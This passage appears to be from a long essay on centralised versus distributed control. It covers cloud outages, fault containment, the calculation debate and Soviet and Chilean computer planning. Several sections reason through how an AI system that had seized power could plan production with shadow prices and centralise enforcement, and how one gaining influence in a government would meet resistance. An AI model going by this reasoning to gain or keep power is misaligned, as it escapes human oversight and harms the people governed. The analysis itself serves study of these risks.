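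Amazon's cloud company, AWS, had a longer failure on 20 October 2025, which its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes. It began in the system that publishes the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use, in the Northern Virginia region. One program writes plans that list the addresses, and three copies of a second program, running in separate places, apply them. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually delayed while another copy applied a much newer plan. Because its check was now out of date, the slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The fast copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which emptied the database's address list. None of the copies could repair the list, so staff had to repair it by hand.

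The copies shared a goal and a planner, but one of them acted on stale information, the danger described in the theory of distributed computing. Shorter cables would hardly have helped, since all the copies were in one region.

The fault then spread to services that used the database. AWS manages its physical servers through leases that its software has to renew every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running kept working normally, but AWS could not start new ones on servers whose leases had expired. When the database returned after more than two and a half hours, the software tried to renew so many leases that they expired again before it could finish. Later, automatic health checks wrongly classified new machines as broken and took working equipment out of service. The disruption lasted more than fourteen hours, although staff had restored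 the original address list in less than three.

Expiring data-centre licences would have the same weakness. If the central register broke down for longer than a licence lasts, every compliant data centre would have to shut down, and bringing them all back could then overload the register.

In a more limited failure at Google's London region on 20 October 2026, a generator controller and its standby had the same flaw. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a fault in an underground cable cut off one data-centre site's main power supply. Staff had disconnected the second supply for repairs, but sensors on the far side of the open switch still detected voltage, so the controller did not start the emergency generators. The standby ran identical logic and did not start them either. The batteries ran down, and one of the region's three zones lost power.

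The other two zones still had power, but work diverted from the failed zone overloaded them, and some of their control-plane programs depended on components that had lost power. The incident lasted just over six hours. Earlier that year, a faulty change to a safety filter shared by all Gemini models on Google's cloud had caused errors in all of them for almost two hours.

### Containing a fault

The usual precaution against a bad change is to introduce it in stages and stop if something breaks. In June 2025, Google did this with its code but not with the data that triggered the bug. It has since promised to distribute such data gradually, which is much slower than its cables allow. If engineers need ten minutes to notice a fault and a change passes through ten regions in turn, the change takes 100 minutes to reach the whole world, compared with a fraction of a second for the signal alone.

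Staging also fails if nobody looks for the right warning signs. Ferguson and colleagues describe a faulty update that reached Orion's four second-tier controllers one at a time, removing a quarter of a data centre's capacity at each step. Important traffic needed less than a quarter of that capacity, so the automatic check found nothing wrong until the update had disabled all four controllers. Google now confirms that each stage has succeeded before starting the next.

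Engineers also divide a system into isolated cells. Suppose a controller has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. Replacing it with four equally reliable controllers, each in charge of a quarter of the system, does not change the average loss. But if failures are independent, the chance of losing the whole system on the same day falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. If a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause that strikes all four, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,000.

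Shared causes of failure are hard to remove. Google had carefully separated Orion's controllers, but it ran them as jobs in Borg, which grouped them differently. In 2019, a maintenance event disabled one of Borg's groups and took down more controllers than the network could tolerate. The switches kept forwarding data, but when the controllers stopped responding, BGP treated the routes as failed and withdrew them. Users lost service even though most of the equipment carrying their data still worked, according to slides by Ferguson and colleagues.

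A network can run on its last known settings only while those settings remain available and suitable. During an outage in 2018, a component of B4 stopped receiving new data and correctly relied on a stored copy. Routine maintenance then restarted the component and erased the copy. Other programs could not tell missing data from an empty network, and their responses caused severe congestion. A power grid can't run on old settings for long, because demand changes from hour to hour.

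A safety check can also "fail open", letting requests through when it breaks. Google plans to make Service Control do this. This is sensible for a billing limit, but a world government enforcing a ban on dangerous laboratories centrally could not accept it, because an attacker would only need to break the check to get around the ban. If the check instead failed closed, blocking all requests when it broke, a bug could stop legitimate work everywhere.

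### Owners, operators or physics?

Power grids and data networks both tend to handle slow, global calculations centrally and fast reactions locally. Someone who expects AI to change this could object that the pattern comes from human limits and divided control. People are slow and cannot watch millions of switches, countries want to run their own grids, and internet companies do not want a rival to choose their routes. On this view, a single AI system that owned everything would have none of these problems.

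The objection is right about many of the boundaries. Europe's control regions mostly follow national borders, and Spain's voltage limit differed from Portugal's because different authorities had set them. The manual switching that proved too slow in the blackout was a human arrangement. The internet uses BGP partly because its networks belong to different owners. Ferguson and colleagues say Google needs BGP to exchange routes with outside networks but chose to use it between its own networks, mainly to simplify connections with older equipment.

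However, ownership cannot explain why Google divides control inside its own data centres, where it owns the switches, the controllers and the building, and software makes the routine decisions. Google is also willing to centralise, and built Orion's predecessor to take control away from individual switches. Yet it still lets a switch react first to a broken link, and Google Research's *Global networking* describes experiments with decentralising network control further, to handle larger networks and react faster.

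The speed of light does not explain the division either. A signal crosses a data centre in about a microsecond, thousands of times faster than a switch reacts to a broken link. Some of the delay arises because the central controller has to recalculate many paths and reprogram many switches. Events sometimes arrived faster than Orion's second tier could process them. More computing power would help with that, and Orion uses little of it. Even in a full-size data centre, no domain needed more than 23 processor cores. The reason Google's engineers stress most for dividing control, in both Orion and Borg, is that a single controller could bring down everything at once.

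The same is true of power stations. A computer in Madrid could run every governor in Spain, because the signal delay would be about 10 milliseconds and a governor has seconds to act. But a broken communication link would then disable governors just when the grid might need them. On a worldwide grid, the longer delay would be another reason to keep governors local.

A more capable AI system could weaken the argument from failure, because it might make fewer mistakes and find them sooner. It could then safely use larger domains than Google does. But better software does not prevent cable faults, fires or sabotage, and a rare mistake does more damage when one controller runs the whole world. An AI system that was the sole owner would probably remove many of today's boundaries and standardise the settings on every generator, but still leave the fastest reactions to local equipment.

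Local equipment can react without goals of its own. A governor follows a setting that the grid's rules prescribe, and a switch avoids a broken link by choosing among paths that Orion has already given it. An attacker who cut the links to the central controller would stop it from changing its policy, but the switches would keep carrying out its last instructions, which the attacker would still have to overcome.

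## Whether a centre can obtain the knowledge it needs

Google's central planners know the capacity of every link they use, because Google installed the links and measures them. An AI system that planned the world's production would have to find out far more, such as which factories had idle machines and how much people would mind going without coffee. Economists have argued for a century about whether any centre could learn such things.

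### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920, the economist Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate by arguing that a central planner could not tell an economical plan from a wasteful one without market prices. Suppose a government owns every mine, factory and railway, and has to choose between steel and concrete for a bridge. Engineers can work out how many tonnes each design needs, but they can't compare tonnes of steel with tonnes of concrete directly. A private builder compares their prices, which reflect what other buyers would pay for the same materials. If the government owns all the steel and concrete, nobody trades them, so there are no prices to compare.

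Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes a scheme in which the government would own the major industries, and the board would raise a price when there was a shortage and lower it when there was a surplus. Consumers would still choose what to buy, and managers would respond to the board's prices as private firms respond to market prices. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), a critical account, calls this kind of scheme a "quasi-market", a term from Mises.

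Suppose that at a price of *p*, factories want to buy 100 − 2*p* tonnes of steel and steelworks want to supply 3*p* tonnes. The board knows neither formula. It starts with a price of 30, at which factories want 40 tonnes and steelworks offer 90. If it changes the price by a tenth of the gap between demand and supply each time, the price falls to 25, then 22.5, then 21.25, and approaches 20, where both quantities are 60 tonnes. The board can overcorrect in this feedback loop, just as the drone's controller can. If it changed the price by half the gap, the price would go from 30 to 5 to 42.5, and the swings would keep growing. The economist Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that with three or more goods, the prices may circle the right values for ever.

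Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was largely a reply to Lange. Hayek accepted that planning would be purely a problem of logic if one mind had all the facts about resources and preferences, but argued that no mind ever does. A shipper may earn a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, while someone else knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. He argued that such facts cannot reach a planner as statistics, because a statistician has to group together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. For example, a table could list 10,000 tonnes of steel beams without showing that half of them are the wrong length.

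Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without having it themselves. In Hayek's example, either a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, so people who use tin economise on it and switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of these people know, or need to know, why the price of tin rose.

Lange's board also announces prices, so the tin example alone does not refute him. But the board's prices are less detailed than market prices and change more slowly. A board that sets one price a month for each standard grade of steel cannot discount forty odd-sized beams that will rust if they stay in a yard past Friday. The yard's owner can telephone a builder and offer a lower price. An AI system could in principle set a separate price for every beam and change it every second, but someone would have to tell it about the beams.

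### Computation, transmission and discovery

People who say that a central planner lacks the necessary knowledge may mean that the calculation is too large, that the facts are too scattered or too hard to put into words, or that the facts do not exist until people trade. AI affects these objections very differently.

Mises raised the problem of calculation in 1922, when he wrote that no single man, "be he the greatest genius ever born", could judge the relative importance of so many goods. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) quotes the passage in an argument against planning by AI. Lange later thought computers had solved this problem. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and proposed solving the equations electronically in less than a second, in an essay that *AI won't fix central planning* (Cosmos Institute) quotes.

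The arithmetic of central planning is no longer a serious obstacle. Suppose an economy makes 10 million products, each from 100 others. To work out how much of each product is needed to supply a given list of final goods, a computer has to add up a billion inputs perhaps a hundred times. One modern AI chip could do that in about a second. Choosing among many possible methods of production takes much longer, and yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a factory, can make the exact best plan infeasible to compute, though markets don't find that plan either.

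A fast computer does not help with beams that nobody has reported. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot put it into words. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea, thought that studying the theory of the motorcar could never replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars have since acquired that skill without anyone writing it down.

Cosmos Institute accepts the point about cars but doubts that it extends to dealings between people. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. Engineers could train a model on many such meetings, but someone would first have to decide what to record, and might include the transcript but not the handshake. This difficulty is real but not permanent, because a bank that found its model missing bad loans could start to record more.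 The amount of tacit knowledge a centre can collect depends on its instruments and on how well its AI learns, and both are improving.

Some facts about what people want cannot be recorded in advance because they do not exist yet. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks how much a reader would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people could not say until they had walked five miles on a hot day and come to a café. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company launched it in 1979 anyway, and people came to want one partly because it existed.

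These examples show that some knowledge arises only when someone tries something, but not that the attempt requires private ownership. A state-owned Sony would have learned just as much by putting the Walkman on sale, provided that customers were free not to buy it, as they would be under Lange's scheme. It is harder to say whether anyone in a state-owned company would have launched it, since Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, did so against the objections of the rest of the company.

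The economist Israel Kirzner called the necessary quality alertness. Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container. She had both at home but had never thought to combine them. This alertness requires ideas and a reason to act on them. A capable AI system might have both, regardless of who owned the factories.

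### How short the messages can be

The tin example suggests that prices carry the least information needed. Economists later turned this idea into theorems, which Segal (2006) reviews in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*. He begins with two people who want the same object and each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If both report their exact values to a centre, they send 4 bits in total. Instead, the first person could report only whether their value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) and let the second decide who gets the object. The second person takes it after "low" unless their own value is 0, and after "high" only if their own value is 3. The object then always goes to someone who values it at least as much as the other person does, using only 2 bits of communication.

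In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved that prices are similarly economical in a classical economy, where people can divide goods as finely as they like and prefer a mixture of goods to a large amount of just one. An allocation is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. With *N* people and *L* goods, confirming that an allocation is efficient takes

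N × (L − 1)

numbers, and no method that rules out simply giving everything to one person can manage with fewer. With 1,000 people and 50 goods, the market announces 49 prices, because one good can serve as money, and 49 quantities for each of 999 people. The remaining quantities follow from people's budgets and from what is left over. That makes 49,000 numbers in all. A full description of everyone's preferences would take infinitely many.

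This supports Hayek's view that people can coordinate without sending everything they know to a centre. It does not favour private markets over Lange's board, which could announce the same 49,000 numbers. The theorem counts only the messages needed to confirm an answer that somebody already has, and finding the answer may take more messages. Segal adds that a planner who had all the information could compute an efficient allocation and impose it without prices.

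Prices work much less well when goods are indivisible and the value of one depends on having another. A radio licence for the north of a country may be worth little to a telephone company that has no licence for the south. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, consider two buyers who divide *L* such items between them. Each buyer may put a different value on every possible bundle, and the number of bundles is

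2^L − 1

Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure certain to find the most valuable division of a set of licences must reveal a price for every possible bundle of them. Three licences can be combined into seven bundles, and thirty into more than a billion.

The proof uses pairs of buyers whose valuations mirror each other, so that every division has the same total value. If one buyer valued a single bundle slightly more, the division that gave them that bundle would become the best. A procedure that had not obtained the buyer's value for that bundle would miss the change.

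Accepting a worse answer does not always make the amount of communication feasible. When there are two buyers, selling everything as one bundle to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. To guarantee more than half, the buyers need to exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. With 100 items, they need at least 10²⁹ bits, which would take more than a million years to send using the entire international internet.

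Markets face this limit as much as planners do. Nisan and Segal counted the messages in every possible procedure, including auctions and private bargaining, and assumed that everyone told the truth. Decentralising the decision does not reduce the number of messages needed, because the buyers still have to learn enough about each other's valuations to identify the best division. A market with one price per item needs far fewer messages but sometimes produces a poor division. A supporter of markets can reply, as Hayek did, that nobody should expect markets to be perfect, but a planner can say the same about planning.

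Many ordinary cases are much easier. If raising the price of one item never reduces demand for the others, one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, like barrels of oil, the buyers can come close to the best division by exchanging very few bits. A planner who can predict roughly what people want also needs to ask fewer questions.

People may lie about what they want. Computer scientists have constructed problems in which finding the right allocation while also giving people a reason to be honest takes exponentially more communication than finding the allocation alone. An AI system that got its information from copies of itself with the same goals would not need that extra communication.

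### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base their case for centralisation on a model of ownership. In their example, two managers each run a café in the same chain, and a headquarters works with both. All three put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes in the case of a manager. They bargain over the proceeds afterwards, so the reward for extra effort depends partly on what each could produce without the others. If the bargaining fails, a manager can carry on alone only if they own the café.

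The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that would remain if the manager worked without headquarters. By Proposition 1, central ownership produces more than local ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when the manager works with headquarters and a single café. If α is 0.2, the same hour adds $12 when the manager works alone. Under the bargaining rule, each party receives the average of what they add across the six orders in which the three parties could join. The manager joins when only headquarters is present in one order, and before headquarters in three. If the managers own their cafés, these four orders contribute $60 × 1/6 + $12 × 3/6 = $16 to the manager's reward for the extra hour.

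If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager earns nothing alone, but the hour adds 60λ dollars when the manager works with headquarters, and a sixth of that is 10λ. The orders in which the manager joins last count the same under central and local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when 10λ is more than 16, or λ is more than 1.6. If λ is 1.8, for example, 10λ is $18, compared with $16 under local ownership. Central ownership also strengthens headquarters' incentive, so it can be better even when λ is somewhat below 1.6.

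Proposition 2 covers knowledge that managers cannot hand over. Headquarters may own both cafés, but it cannot run either one without the manager who knows the neighbourhood, so it cannot offer one manager the benefits of coordination while the other is absent. Under central ownership, the manager's $18 falls to $10, while local ownership still gives $16. Headquarters' incentive is the same under either form of ownership, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's argument in the model's terms. If AI can record what the managers know and transfer it to headquarters, Proposition 1 applies again.

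In Proposition 3, there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table gives the threshold for 100 cafés when α is 0.2.

| Cafés that headquarters can process | Coordination gain that guarantees central ownership is better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

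A headquarters that can follow all hundred cafés needs a coordination gain of about 20 per cent to meet this condition. If it could follow only ten, it would need an implausibly large gain.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves make exceptions for signal delay and incomplete contracts. The first is narrow on Earth, because few economic decisions are as urgent as those in electronic trading. The second is broader, because even AI systems cannot foresee every situation, and they may create new ones by reacting to each other. An AI system on the spot may therefore need the authority to deal with surprises. AI could also help some cafés manage better on their own by giving each one a copy of headquarters' expertise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation to win where the cafés depend heavily on one another.

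The model assumes that AI makes local knowledge transferable and derives what would follow, so evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer examples, such as retail chains whose headquarters decide what each shop stocks. They also concede that AI may continue to do badly in rare situations with little data.

A café chain also buys its flour and rents its premises at market prices. Davidson cites the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that a firm can tell whether each of its departments is profitable only by comparing its costs with prices outside the firm. The model does not cover a single firm that owned everything, which would have no outside prices to use and would face the problem that Mises described.

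### Current replies from Hayek's side

Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, especially inside firms and governments, but argues that such planning works best within a competitive market. An AI system can simulate prices, but in Zou's view these differ from real prices, which result from owners making profits and losses. He also expects a comprehensive planner to have trouble getting truthful reports, and people to game whatever it measures.

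Davidson relies more on the limits of AI itself. He argues that systems trained on past data cannot notice an opportunity that nobody has seen before, and cites the economists Phelan and Wenzel, who wrote in 2023 that planning would need "an artificially intelligent entrepreneur". Thinking Machines agrees with Davidson about planning, but observes that leading AI models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. Nobody had found those proofs before, so they were not in the training data. Business ideas are harder to check than proofs, but the claim that AI can only repeat the past is no longer credible.

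In its July 2026 statement, Thinking Machines argues that success in mathematics will not carry over to running an economy. Mathematics and chess have fixed goals that people can state exactly, and they contain no hidden facts. A shopkeeper has many changing aims and constantly learns things from customers that outsiders cannot easily see. The company builds tools that let customers train their own models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The distinction is still useful for checking how fixed a particular planner's goal is and how much of the information it needs is hidden.

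Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, gave several reasons why the traditional objections to central planning might weaken after human-level AI in an interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. The people who observe something now also have to interpret it, but cheap sensors could send raw data to a centre for processing. The centre could also run much larger models than the workers, whereas chief executives do not have much bigger brains than their staff. And AI workers might not need a market's rewards to do their jobs well.

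However, AI would also give a planner more to plan by making the economy larger and more complex. Patel suggests that Apple, with its present computers, could run the economy of the ancient Mesopotamian city of Uruk but not that of today's world. Erdil guesses that central planning would probably not be optimal, though he does not think anyone has worked through the question in much detail. They are comparing efficiency, but a planner with no rivals could accept some waste. It could also keep the economy simpler, for example by making fifty kinds of screw instead of five thousand.

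### A planner that does not care what people want

Most of the debate assumes that the planner is trying to satisfy consumers, but an AI system that had seized power might have other aims. Suppose it wants only to maximise computing power. It has 100 units of electricity and 150 units of copper, and can build two kinds of data centre.

| Design | Electricity used | Copper used | Computing produced |
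|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The best plan is to build 30 of design A and 40 of design B, which uses up both inputs and produces 250 units of computing. The same calculation shows that one more unit of either electricity or copper would add one unit of computing. The AI system can use these values as prices when it judges new designs. If an engineer proposes one that needs 3 units of electricity and 2 of copper to produce 4 units of computing, the system can reject it at once, because the same inputs would produce 5 units elsewhere. It can make this comparison even though nobody has bought, sold or privately owned either input. Hayek himself wrote that a single mind with all the data would have to use values of this kind.

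Mises's objection therefore fails against a planner that has a definite goal of its own and knows the figures in the table. The examples of the sparkling water and the Walkman don't apply to such a planner, because it doesn't need to know what people would enjoy. The claim that markets create knowledge is a stronger argument against a benevolent planner. If an AI system distributed resources for people's own good, as Amodei has suggested one might, it would have to find out what they wanted and keep finding out as they changed their minds.

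An indifferent planner would still have to find out how much copper was in the ground and whether design B worked as well as the engineers expected. But it could learn this from surveys and experiments, without any customers. It would be more vulnerable than a market to mistakes. In a market, firms act on different guesses, and those that guess right survive. A single planner that misjudged a design might build it everywhere, unless it tested several designs side by side.

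People's preferences would matter again wherever the planner depended on human workers. Hayek wrote that others can use a person's special knowledge only by leaving the decisions that depend on it to that person or by making them "with his active coöperation". An engineer who resented the new regime could keep quiet about a turbine that sounded wrong. The planner would depend less on workers as machines took over their work.

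The AI system could also leave markets running and buy what it needed with tax revenue. If it bought a great deal of copper, the price would rise and other buyers would use less, as in Hayek's example of tin. The AI system would not have to know who they were or what they used the copper for. It would need only enough control to collect taxes and stop anyone from threatening it, so it could centralise enforcement and leave most knowledge dispersed.

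## Attempts to plan production by computer

Governments have seldom tried to plan an economy by computer. The Soviet Union balanced its plans largely by hand and declined to build the national computer network that might have helped. Chile built part of a smaller system in the early 1970s, but a military coup ended the project. Private firms have gone further, but only within their own shops and warehouses. These attempts ran into different obstacles: slow messages, weak computers, bad data, poor incentives and politics. A more capable AI system would remove only some of these obstacles.

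### Balancing the Soviet plan

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, used a method called material balances. For each major product, its staff listed every source of supply on one side of a sheet and every use on the other, then changed the figures until the two sides matched. Gosplan drew up about 2,000 of these balances, and other agencies drew up tens of thousands more. By one common count, the Soviet economy made about 12 million different products.

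Changing one balance upset others. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, making a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and final users want 100 tonnes of each. The planners start with those amounts, add the inputs needed to make them, and recalculate the inputs for the new totals.

| Round | Steel planned (tonnes) | Coal planned (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
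| 1 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 115 | 155 |
| 3 | 115.5 | 157.5 |
| 4 | 115.75 | 157.75 |
| Exact answer | 115.79 | 157.89 |

Planners who stopped after one round would order 110 tonnes of steel and 150 of coal. Making those amounts would use 15 tonnes of steel and 55 of coal, so final users would get only 95 tonnes of each. Gosplan's staff had time for only a few rounds. They closed many of the remaining gaps by cutting supplies to low-priority users, such as makers of consumer goods, or by telling factories to manage with less material.

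Fifty rounds for ten million products with 200 direct inputs each take about 100 billion multiplications and additions, which a modern computer can easily do. If each round adds 55 per cent as much as the round before, the error left after fifty rounds is about one part in ten trillion. At 82 per cent, the error is still only about one part in 20,000.

### Finding a good plan

A balanced plan might supply every user with steel but still make the steel in the most wasteful furnaces. To choose among methods of production, a planner can use linear programming, which finds the best combination of quantities within a set of limits. This is a much larger calculation than balancing a plan, as Cosma Shalizi explained in the essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012).

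For standard methods, the guaranteed solution time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer can solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. A plan also has to distinguish goods by place and date, because steel in Omsk in March is no use to a builder in Kiev in January, and this might require a thousand times as many variables. The solution time would then rise by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, to about a thousand years.

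This estimate comes from a guarantee that covers even the hardest cases, and real planning problems may be easier. Most products need only a few of the millions of possible inputs, and newer methods take advantage of that. An AI data centre also does many millions of times as many operations per second as the desktop computer Shalizi had in mind. If the work divided well among its chips, the computation could take hours instead of a thousand years. But ten times as many variables would take about 3,000 times as long, which would limit how much detail a planner could add.

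Shalizi has other objections that do not depend on computing speed. Large factories often produce more cheaply than small ones. Linear programming cannot represent these economies of scale, and no known method reliably finds the best plan once they are included. Someone also has to decide what the plan should maximise, and people disagree about that for political reasons. An AI system with a definite goal of its own would avoid this last difficulty.

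The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made the best-known case for feasibility in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They argued that a planner needs only a balanced and reasonably good plan, and that the supercomputers of the time could produce one. In their scheme, computers balance production in physical units and calculate how much labour goes into each product, including the labour in its inputs. Shops set prices so that demand matches the available stock. If a coat that takes ten hours of labour sells for the equivalent of twelve, the planners order more coats, and if it sells for eight, they order fewer. This resembles Lange's price-setting board, but only for consumer goods.

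Cockshott and Cottrell were right that the arithmetic was manageable. But their computers would still need accurate figures for how much coal each steelworks uses, and those figures would have to come from the steelworks.

### False reports

Soviet managers often had reason to mislead the planners. A manager's bonus depended on meeting the target, and planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output. Suppose a factory can make 110 tonnes a month and has a target of 100. A manager who makes 110 earns a slightly larger bonus for a year and then faces a target of 110. The manager is safer making 101 and hiding the spare capacity.

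Managers also asked for more materials than they needed, because a factory that ran short would miss its target. Planners knew this and cut everyone's requests, which punished honest managers and taught them to exaggerate too. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan even reported millions of tonnes of cotton that did not exist, and the state paid for it.

Faster computers do not correct inaccurate figures. If the steel and coal industries in the example both overstate their needs by 10 per cent, more rounds of calculation bring the planners closer to an exact balance of 165 tonnes of coal instead of the correct 158.

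An AI system could check many reports independently, for instance by comparing claims about cotton with satellite images of the fields. It could also put copies of itself in charge of factories, and these copies would have no bonus to protect. But as long as people ran the factories, they would have the same reasons to hide spare capacity, and a more capable planner might lead them to hide it better.

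### The network the Politburo turned down

In 1962, Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. He wanted one main computing centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and about 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, all connected by telephone lines. Anyone with permission could have used the network from any terminal. An early version would have replaced cash with electronic payments, but Glushkov dropped that part as too controversial. The historian Benjamin Peters tells the story of OGAS in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

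Glushkov estimated that OGAS, his proposed computer network for managing the Soviet economy, would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, and he promised savings of about five times as much. Cosmos Institute puts the cost at more than a trillion of today's dollars and attributes the government's refusal to fund the network to its price. Peters argues that rivalry between government departments mattered more.

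The army had already been involved in a similar rivalry. In 1959, Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and computer scientist, suggested that civilian planners share a network of military computers. His superiors were furious, and he lost his post and his party membership.

The Politburo considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, were both absent. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, argued for more modest uses of computers. He had seen poultry farms near Minsk where computers controlled the lights and music to make hens lay more eggs. Peters believes Garbuzov's real worry was that OGAS would strengthen a rival, the Central Statistical Administration. Much of this account comes from Glushkov's recollections, so it may be unfair to his opponents.

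The Politburo approved computers for individual factories and ministries but not the national network to connect them. Ministries then built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. Other groups had reasons to welcome the network's rejection. Factory managers did not want Moscow to inspect their stocks, officials feared for their jobs, and reforming economists thought a better planning system would delay the market reforms they wanted.

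Telephone lines would have been fast enough for a plan that changed daily or weekly, so slow communication did not defeat OGAS. Political resistance stopped the project before anyone could find out whether the data would have been good enough. An AI system that had already seized power would not need a finance minister's approval, but one still gaining influence within a government might well meet the same resistance, since officials would again lose budgets and secrets to it.

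### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende's socialist government took office in Chile in November 1970. By the end of 1971, it had nationalised more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, according to the historian Eden Medina, in *How to Manage a National Economy*. The state development corporation, CORFO, had to oversee them all, though it had never managed industries on this scale. Its technical manager, a 28-year-old engineer named Fernando Flores, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help.

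Beer based his designs on the human nervous system. He thought every lasting organisation had five levels, and that each of its parts had the same five levels. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) shows how the model applied to Chilean industry.

| Level | In one enterprise | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Manager appointed by the government | Head of CORFO |
| 4 | Office for future development | Planning staff, with an operations room and an economic simulator |
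| 3 | Operations manager | General management |
| 2 | Information office | Telex network and data processing |
| 1 | Individual plants | Committees for sectors such as textiles and steel |

The plants were to run themselves in normal times. The operations manager would keep them in balance, and the top two levels would step in only when the lower levels could not fix a serious problem. Beer took this principle from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which implied that a few people at the top could never match the variety of events in the factories.

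Chile had few computers, and the project could use only one mainframe. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that, for communications, the team found 400 telex machines that a previous government had bought but never installed. A telex machine is a typewriter that sends text to another over a telephone line or radio link.

Engineers visited each plant and chose about five figures to monitor, such as its use of energy or raw materials. They added the proportion of workers absent, which Beer treated as a measure of "social unease". Each enterprise sent its figures to Santiago once a day. A program then compared them with their normal range and used statistical forecasting to estimate whether an unusual reading was a blip, a sudden lasting change or the start of a trend.

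If a figure was out of range, the system would alert the enterprise's manager first and allow a fixed time to solve the problem. If the problem remained, the alert would go to the sector's committee, and later to CORFO's management. For example, if a textile mill began to run short of cotton on a Monday and its manager had five days to respond, the committee would learn of the shortage on Saturday unless the manager had dealt with it. A longer period would give the mill more freedom, but an unsolved shortage would do more damage before anyone else could help. Beer called the choice of this period "designing freedom".

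The telex lines were fast enough. At the usual speed of about 400 characters a minute, a plant could send its figures in less than ten seconds. The delays came from people and from the queue for the computer. The project's staff had to keep reminding managers to send their data. At one point the first mainframe took more than 48 hours to return results, so the team moved to a less busy one. Enterprises that sent their figures late received warnings about events that had already happened, so they had little reason to catch up.

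Managers had less freedom in practice than in Beer's design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that figures arrived every afternoon and the results went straight to CORFO, without anyone first alerting the managers or waiting for them to solve the problem. Once the centre received all the data, local autonomy lasted only as long as the centre chose not to intervene. Beer worried that a government could adopt his tools without his principles and use them for oppression. In 1973, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa asked him to build similar systems.

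The team planned to connect thirty enterprises by August 1972. By May 1973, the system covered 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, or more than a hundred enterprises. Other parts stayed unfinished:

- The simulator, which was meant to let officials test policies before adopting them, never got beyond experiments. Its early results were poor, and the team blamed out-of-date statistics.
- The operations room was a prototype with seven futuristic chairs and hand-drawn slides. When Allende tried it at the end of December 1972, the summer heat upset the electronics and the buttons brought up the wrong slides.
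- Workers were supposed to help model their own factories. Engineers often dealt only with managers, and most workers never heard of the system.

One member of the team wrote in 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea. The system also measured only production. Chile's worst economic problems by then were inflation, shortages, hoarding and a lack of foreign credit, which daily figures from factories could not have solved.

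The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and abandoned the project. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) reports that one soldier stabbed the slides with a knife. The coup had nothing to do with flaws in the software. The system never ran as a whole, so nobody can know how well it would have worked, and both enthusiasts and critics of planning should be cautious about citing it.

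### The strike of October 1972

The telex network faced its hardest test in October 1972, when 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest against the government and some of them blocked roads. Nobody had designed the network for such a crisis. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for sectors such as transport, energy and food, and linked them by telex. About 2,000 messages a day reported which roads were open, where fuel was short and which trucks were available.

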